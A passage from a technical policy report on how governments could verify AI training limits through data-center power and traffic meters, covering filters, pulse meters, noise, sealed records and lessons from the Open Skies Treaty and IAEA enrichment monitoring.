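| 1 second | 131 GB on average | Up to 8.1 GB in a burst | 85 kB | Which chips exchanged data |
| 1 minute | 7.8 TB | Up to 8.1 GB in a burst | 5 MB | Also the length of a short step |
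| 1 day | 11,300 TB | 1.1 TB | 7 GB | Also the timing of exchanges and of most short jobs |

The figures in the table are calculated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only 15-second samples, five-minute averages and hourly totals, on much smaller models. One-second counts would probably show individual exchanges, since *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) estimates that a single exchange can last seconds.

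Ordinary training is unmistakable at all three intervals. Training with rare exchanges is harder to identify, because its daily total of 1.1 TB is close to the 0.8 TB that a host needs to load the model once. If a clause adds both directions together, the verifier could confuse the two. The verifier should receive a separate count for each direction, because loading only sends data into the group, while training sends about as much out as in. Per-minute counts would help further, because a model loads in one short burst while training exchanges recur.

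### Rack or hall

A traffic meter does not record a training run that fits inside its boundary. At the Meta site described earlier, one hall holds about 4,200 GB200 chips. On the same assumptions as before, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days without sending any gradients out of the hall. A rack of 36 chips would need more than 90 years, though it could reach a cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 months.

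A smaller boundary therefore makes smaller training runs detectable, but it also makes legitimate inference easier to mistake for training. DeepSeek has spread one copy of a model over 18 servers to generate answers, and those servers exchange data constantly. If the verifier metered each rack, this traffic could look like training. The boundary should be as small as possible while still containing the largest group of servers that the host needs to serve one model. Some hardware makes this difficult. Cankaya notes that a pod of Google's TPUs can contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire leading training run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through a tap placed between pods.

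Traffic counts are also a poor way to check a compute cap or a shutdown. A group of chips can work at full power for months while sending almost nothing across its boundary, so a count near zero doesn't show that the chips are idle. The verifier still needs the energy total to check either one.

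## Building a resolution limit that both governments can check

If a treaty limits how fine a hall's power readings may be, both governments need to be able to check that the meter keeps to that limit. If the meter samples quickly and its software averages the readings before reporting them, the host has to trust that the software doesn't also store or leak the fast ones. The host could instead supply a filter that slows the meter down, but then the verifier would have to trust that the filter removes no more than the treaty allows. A filter that blocked everything above 0.3 Hz would look just like one that blocked everything above 2 Hz, but the 0.3 Hz filter would hide nearly every training run that a hall meter could otherwise detect.

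Some designs prevent the meter from recording fine detail, while others let the meter record it and rely on software, seals or keys to keep it from the verifier.

### An analog filter

The simplest limit is an electronic filter that removes fast variation before the meter's converter turns the signal into numbers. Another circuit first multiplies current by voltage to produce a small signal proportional to power, and the filter smooths that signal. It can't act on the supply current directly because the current reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second.

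A common type, the Butterworth filter, lets through this share of a swing with frequency *f*:

1 ÷ √[1 + (*f* ÷ *f*꜀)²ⁿ]

Here *f*꜀ is the cutoff frequency and *n* is the filter's order, which rises with the number of components. With a cutoff of 2 Hz, the shares are as follows.

| Frequency of the swing | Order 1 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 89% | 99.8% |
| 1.7 Hz | 76% | 89% |
| 5 Hz | 37% | 2.6% |
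| 20 Hz | 10% | 0.01% |

The fourth-order filter preserves the training cadences the verifier needs and removes most of the fine pattern within each step. But it still lets through 43% of a 2.4 Hz swing, which a meter taking the minimum 3.4 readings a second would record as a 1 Hz rhythm. Taking ten readings a second would avoid this error and reveal little more about the host's work, because the filter has already weakened the faster detail.

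A rival who knows the filter's design could try to reverse it by amplifying what remains of the fast signal. How well this works depends on how finely the converter rounds. On a 10-megawatt scale, a 12-bit converter has 4,096 steps of about 2.4 kilowatts each. A 1-megawatt swing at 20 Hz shrinks to 100 watts after the filter, so rounding hides most of it. A 24-bit converter has steps of 0.6 watts, so a rival could restore much of the swing if the converter also took readings fast enough. The clause therefore has to specify the converter's precision as well as the filter.

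Both sides can test the filter with ordinary laboratory equipment by feeding in swings of known frequency and measuring what comes out. The host also needs to check that no wire leaves the box ahead of the filter, and the verifier needs to check that the host hasn't added a second filter or a battery between the chips and the box. The design's main drawback is that nobody can change the limit without opening the sealed box.

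### A meter that counts energy

A pulse meter sends a pulse each time a fixed amount of energy passes through it, and the size of that amount limits how much the pulses can reveal. In the hypothetical hall that averages 8.8 megawatts, a meter that sends a pulse for every kilowatt-hour would send more than two a second, and the pulses would come faster while the chips compute than while they synchronize. With one pulse per 100 kilowatt-hours, the pulses would be about 41 seconds apart.

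Even these widely spaced pulses can leak information if the verifier records exactly when each one arrives. During the computing phase, the hall uses up to 0.2 kilowatt-hours more than it would at its average rate, which can shift a pulse by about 0.08 seconds. A rival with the exact times of thousands of pulses could search these shifts for a repeating pattern. The counter should therefore record only how many pulses fall in each reporting interval.

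This kind of rounding barely affects an energy cap. Energy left over at the end of one hour counts toward the first pulse of the next, so the total for a 41-day run is off by at most one pulse, or 100 kilowatt-hours out of about 8.7 gigawatt-hours.

To test the meter, both sides can run a known load through it and count the pulses. The host can also attach its own counter to the same output. Most modern pulse meters take rapid readings internally, so the host has to confirm that the pulse output is the only way data can leave. A rigged meter could still leak data by moving a pulse from one hour to the next, but only at about one bit an hour. A dishonest host could block some of the pulses on their way to the counter. Inspectors would discover this if the meter also kept a running total that nobody could reset.

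### Averaging in sealed software

An ordinary digital meter could average its own readings using firmware (built-in software) that both governments have approved. This is the most adaptable design, since the same meter could report hourly totals in normal times and four readings a second during an investigation, but it is harder for the host to trust because the fast readings exist inside the meter.

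Both governments can read the source code, compile it separately, and compare the result with what is stored in the device. This doesn't rule out an altered chip, but they can limit how much data such a chip could store or send by restricting the device's memory and output. At ten two-byte readings a second, a day's record takes up 1.7 megabytes. A device with 4 kilobytes of memory can hold less than four minutes of it. If the device releases a single 16-bit figure each hour, it can send no more than 384 bits a day, while the day's full record contains about 14 million.

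A rigged treaty meter could still work out the step time internally and hide it in the last digits of a few hourly totals, because ten bits are enough to give the step time to one part in a thousand. To make this harder, the host can run its own meter on the same cable and insist that the treaty meter round its totals. The treaty meter could then misreport a total undetected only when the true total was close to a rounding boundary.

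The verifier worries that the host will replace the firmware or feed the sensor a false signal. The device can sign each report with a secret key. The signature shows that the figure came from that device, but not that the current it measured was genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest using security cameras to check that nobody tampers with verification equipment.

### Adding random noise

The device could instead add a random number to each figure. Computer scientists have a formal standard for this kind of protection, called differential privacy. Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues (2026), in *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy*, define it for a sequence of inputs. If two sequences differ in only one entry, then for any set of possible outputs,

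chance with one sequence ≤ *e*^ε × chance with the other + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The paper is about sharing limited resources among users, such as data center tenants with a common energy budget, but the definition also shows how much protection noise can give a metered hall. Suppose each entry is an hour of power use, δ is zero and ε is 0.1. Changing one hour's use then changes the chance of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1. A 41-day run changes 984 entries, so the guarantee limits the factor only to *e*^98.4, a 43-digit number, which gives the run no meaningful protection.

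A short calculation shows the same weakness. Independent noise with a standard deviation of *s* shrinks to *s* ÷ √*n* when someone averages *n* figures. Suppose the device adds noise of 0.5 megawatts to each hourly figure. An experiment that draws 0.5 megawatts for one hour is then no larger than the noise. A run that draws the same power for 60 days appears in 1,440 figures, and the average noise falls to

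0.5 ÷ √1,440 ≈ 0.013 megawatts.

The run is 38 times as large, so anyone who can predict the rest of the hall's load can see it easily.

A training rhythm also persists. If the device took ten readings a second in the hypothetical hall and added noise of 3 megawatts to each, the noise would be as large as the hall's power swing. But five minutes contain 3,000 readings, and fitting a steady 1 Hz wave to them would give the wave's height, which is about 1.8 megawatts, to within 3 × √(2 ÷ 3,000), or about 0.08 megawatts. Drift in the cadence would make the rhythm harder for a rival to detect but probably wouldn't hide it.

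| What the host wants to hide | Independent noise | Hourly averages |
|---|---|---|
| A one-hour experiment | Hides it if the noise is large enough | Do little to hide it |
| The length of a training step | Hides it only from someone with a short record | Hide it |
| The energy used by a two-month run | Does not hide it | Do not hide it |

Adding noise therefore works well when the host wants to hide brief experiments and the verifier needs only long-term totals. It is a poor substitute for averaging when the host wants to hide a pattern that repeats millions of times.

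Each side also has reason to distrust the source of the random numbers. A verifier that could predict them could subtract the noise, and a host that could choose them could cancel out a hidden load. The device could combine a secret number from each government, which makes the result unpredictable as long as at least one government chose its number at random. The device must also never add fresh noise to the same measurement and report it again, because averaging 100 such reports would reduce the noise tenfold. Inspectors can't check any single noisy figure, so they would have to connect a known load and examine the spread of many readings.

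### A device that releases only a verdict

An information barrier measures in detail but releases only an agreed answer. One proposed form is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a version whose enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one kind in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using such devices in military data centers with no outside connection, so that only minimal statements of compliance would leave.

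A barrier for a hall meter could be simpler. It would read the power several times a second, search internally for a training rhythm, and show a green or red light once a day. If it works as designed, the verifier learns one bit a day and never sees the step time.

The parties would have to fix the question in advance, including the search range and the alarm threshold. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built searches 23 frequencies. If the verifier could change the range each day, it could find the rhythm's frequency in five days by repeatedly halving the range. A verifier that could adjust the alarm threshold could learn the score in the same way.

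The two sides could test the barrier by playing recordings of training, disguised training and inference into its sensor, in an order the verifier chooses. If the host built the device, it could secretly make the light stay green whenever the hall's power followed a particular pattern, and the tests would probably not include that pattern by chance. A verifier that built the device could make it send out information through small delays in changing the light.

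The parties could reduce both risks by ordering 20 identical devices, choosing one at random for the hall and taking several others apart. A builder who wanted to be sure of corrupting the installed device would have to corrupt all 20, which would make discovery more likely.

A red light also doesn't identify its cause. Some scientific programs and regular inference jobs have the same kind of rhythm as training, and neither side could show from the light alone which one set it off. The parties need a way to get more detail when that happens.

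### Records that stay sealed until an alarm

The meter could keep its fast readings on site, in storage that neither government can open alone. Ten readings a second for a year come to about 630 megabytes, which fits on a small memory card. The meter would encrypt each day's readings with a different key and split that key between the two governments. It would also give the verifier a daily hash of the record, so the host couldn't alter the record later without the verifier noticing.

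The leak is then limited to the days whose readings the parties unseal. If the hourly totals looked wrong for one week in March, inspectors could unseal that week's readings and leave the rest of the year sealed. A joint team could examine the readings on a computer that never leaves the building and take away only a written finding. This wouldn't fully protect the step time, since an inspector could remember it.

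The design fails if a guilty host refuses to hand over its half of the key. A treaty could treat refusal as a violation or place a copy of that half with a neutral body. The host may suspect that the verifier will invent alarms to obtain data. An annual quota of openings would limit this.

The parties might also let the verifier open some days of the record at random, which would discourage cheating even when nothing looked wrong. If a 41-day run took place during the year, the verifier would have a 76% chance of opening at least one day of it with 12 random openings, and a 91% chance with 20. The verifier would still have to recognize the run in the record, and an honest host would reveal its training cadence on each opened day.

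### Wording that gives detail away

Even a well-built meter can reveal too much if the treaty clause is badly written, for example if it limits the sampling rate without setting an integration window. Suppose the meter takes one very brief snapshot per second and the power draw during training repeats steadily at 0.9 Hz. Each snapshot falls nine-tenths of a cycle after the last, so ten snapshots capture ten different points of the cycle. A rival could reorder them to reconstruct the power curve of a typical training step in some detail. Some oscilloscopes use this method to display signals too fast for them to record directly.

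Omitting the anti-alias filter causes the same leak, because a filter would have removed the fast detail before the snapshot. If the clause doesn't mention a filter, a host could also install a sharp one after the verifier has tuned its detector on unfiltered data, then argue that it had complied.

Overlapping totals are a less obvious problem. Suppose a device gives the energy used over the past hour and updates that figure every minute. Subtracting the 11:00 figure from the 11:01 figure gives

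energy used from 11:00 to 11:01 − energy used from 10:00 to 10:01.

If the hall was off for maintenance from 10:00 to 11:00, the second term is zero, and the rival learns the first term exactly. Repeating the subtraction gives the rival a value for every minute from 11:00 to 12:00, which it can then use to calculate the next hour's values. It can continue this way for as long as the device runs, turning hourly totals into a one-minute record. To prevent this, the clause should require consecutive, non-overlapping intervals, and any other agreement covering the same hall should use the same start times.

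Several coarse meters can also be combined into a fine one. Four meters that each take one snapshot a second, started a quarter of a second apart, together take four snapshots a second. If nine meters add independent noise to the same total, a rival can average their readings and cut the noise to a third. A rival can also subtract readings taken at different places. If a site draws 150 megawatts and the host allows meters on 19 of its 20 halls, which together draw 142.4, then the unmetered hall and any shared equipment draw 7.6. The clause should therefore limit everything the verifier receives about a given boundary, rather than limiting each meter separately.

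### The 30-centimeter limit in the Open Skies Treaty

Governments have negotiated a limit on resolution before, in the Treaty on Open Skies (signed in 1992, in force since 2002). The treaty lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites. As Spitzer explains in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018), the negotiators wanted to be able to identify vehicles and aircraft in general but not to see technical details such as a tank's antenna.

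The official text of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits ordinary and video cameras to a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, infrared sensors to 50 centimeters and radar to 3 meters. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members.

A camera sees finer detail when it flies lower, so the members enforce the limit by setting a minimum height for each camera. UNIDIR's *Open Skies*, a book from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how they find it. The aircraft makes at least five passes over a target painted with 19 pairs of black bars, from 50 down to 6.25 centimeters wide. Ten analysts from different countries examine the negatives, and each picks the narrowest pair that is still distinguishable. The team discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the other eight. The minimum height is the average, over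 all passes, of

*H* × (30 ÷ *L*) × (0.4 ÷ *K*)^0.45,

where *H* is the height of the pass in meters, *L* is the measured resolution in centimeters, and *K* is the contrast of the target in the image. If analysts can separate 25-centimeter bars from 1,500 meters at the agreed contrast of 0.4, the camera must stay above 1,800 meters. If the contrast was only 0.3 that day, the minimum rises to about 2,050 meters, because the camera would do better in clearer conditions. In practice, the members agreed to tolerate a resolution anywhere from 25 to 35 centimeters.

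Other members can inspect the aircraft as well as the pictures. The certification rules, in a copy of the treaty published by the nonproliferation group NTI, require 60 days' notice and normally allow up to 40 participants, with no more than four from any state. They may spend three eight-hour periods examining the aircraft on the ground, and its owner has to open any panel that hides part of a sensor. The participants then write a joint report. If they can't agree on it, the aircraft can't be used for observation flights, but states that didn't take part can't reject the result.

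The members still had trouble with the definition. The treaty measures resolution by the width of one bar, whereas photographers usually count a bar plus the space beside it. UNIDIR notes that the 30-centimeter limit is therefore 60 centimeters by the usual measure, and that many participants were disappointed to find the images less sharp than they had expected. A clause that promises "one-second data" could lead to a similar misunderstanding.

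The treaty also restricts ways of combining coarse images. An aircraft may carry no more than one panoramic camera, one camera pointing straight down and two pointing to the sides. Unless both parties agree, it may not circle a point or cross the same point twice. The crew may not transmit data during the flight, and both parties watch as the film is sealed in a container. The observed state has a right to a copy, so it knows what the other side has learned. Each of these rules has a close equivalent for a power meter.

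The change from film to digital cameras caused the main technical dispute. The members adopted rules for certifying digital cameras in 2010, after several years of work, and Russia had the first one certified in 2014. Secrecy News' *Two Views of the Open Skies Treaty* (2017) reports that General Robin Rand of the US Air Force warned Congress that Russia could keep the raw image data and later sharpen it beyond the treaty's limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict of the US Navy told Congress he saw no significant concern, because commercial satellites offered similar resolution. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, quotes another general, Vincent Stewart, who shared Rand's worry about later processing.

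Both arguments apply to meters. Rand's is a reason to enforce the limit before anyone records the data, because a filter doesn't limit what a rival learns if the rival can reverse it. Benedict's supports comparing what the meter reveals with what a rival can already learn from satellites and grid records.

The certification rule caused a problem in September 2018, when 23 states examined a new Russian aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, only the United States refused to sign, even though members had already approved the same camera on two other Russian aircraft. It gave no explanation and changed its position about a week later. A metering clause could avoid such a deadlock by keeping the old certified meter in use until the parties approve a new one.

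The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that the American withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and that Russia passed a law the following year to leave. The United States cited concerns about Russian compliance, and the disputes that Spitzer describes were mostly about where aircraft could fly, such as a Russian limit on flights over Kaliningrad. The 30-centimeter limit seems to have held up better than the political agreement around it.

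A meter is harder to protect than an observation aircraft because it stays in the host's building all year. The aircraft visits for a few days, and members can inspect it before each flight.

### Scales and monitors in enrichment plants

The IAEA has to leave instruments running in plants whose operators also have secrets. A gas centrifuge plant spins uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA wants to know whether the plant is secretly making weapons material, and the operator wants to protect the design and performance of its centrifuges.

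Inspections every few months are too infrequent. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a large commercial plant whose operator reconfigures one-eighth of its capacity. By the IAEA's standard, the plant could then make enough weapons-usable uranium for 17 bombs a month, or one about every 42 hours. They conclude that unattended instruments could detect this quickly enough to prompt a follow-up inspection.

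Load cells, the scales that weigh the cylinders of uranium gas entering and leaving the process, are one such instrument. *The real time mass evaluation system as a tool for detection* points out that operators already use them and that they are outside the centrifuge hall. The weights would show if the plant took in more uranium than it sent out, or if the flow changed without explanation.

But frequent weighing also shows how fast the plant works. Garner and Whitaker (2013) warn that inspectors using this data must protect the operator's proprietary and classified information, and safeguards researchers have suggested collecting it less often for that reason. At Georges Besse II, a French plant, European inspectors receive load-cell data every ten minutes. In Goldston and colleagues' scenario, the plant would make about 0.4% of one bomb's worth of material in that time. Ten-minute readings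 are therefore easily frequent enough for the treaty question, and a drafter could choose a power meter's reporting interval the same way.

*Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants* separates several decisions that a single limit would combine. The parties have to identify which sensitive data the inspectors need, when the IAEA takes custody of it on site, and how much of it may leave the site. A data center could make the same distinctions, keeping ten readings a second in joint custody inside the building and sending only daily totals abroad. Planners for an American enrichment plant also considered a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction, because the operator feared that a connection to the IAEA would make its own systems easier to attack.

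The IAEA's On-Line Enrichment Monitor limits the leak differently, by measuring something close to the treaty question itself. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, whose laboratories developed it, a detector beside a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235. The count depends on both the enrichment level and the amount of gas, so the monitor also measures temperature and pressure to estimate the gas density. In simplified form,

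enrichment level ∝ gamma rays counted per second ÷ gas density.

The result shows whether the uranium is too highly enriched, but on its own it doesn't show how much the plant produces. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA had begun installing these monitors with its standard protections against physical tampering and data theft.

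A data-center device could similarly release the ratio of a hall's metered energy to the energy predicted for its declared jobs. If the ratio were 1.04, the verifier would learn that the hall used 4% more energy than predicted, but not how much it used in total. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a host can change how much energy its chips use per operation, whereas a plant operator can't change the fact that highly enriched uranium emits more gamma rays per gram than low-enriched uranium.

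Both kinds of instrument also miss whatever bypasses them. An enrichment monitor on a main pipe wouldn't directly detect centrifuges that the operator had disconnected and was running separately. The IAEA therefore also checks that a plant matches its declared design. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for hidden rooms in data centers, and inspectors could trace the power cables on the same visit.
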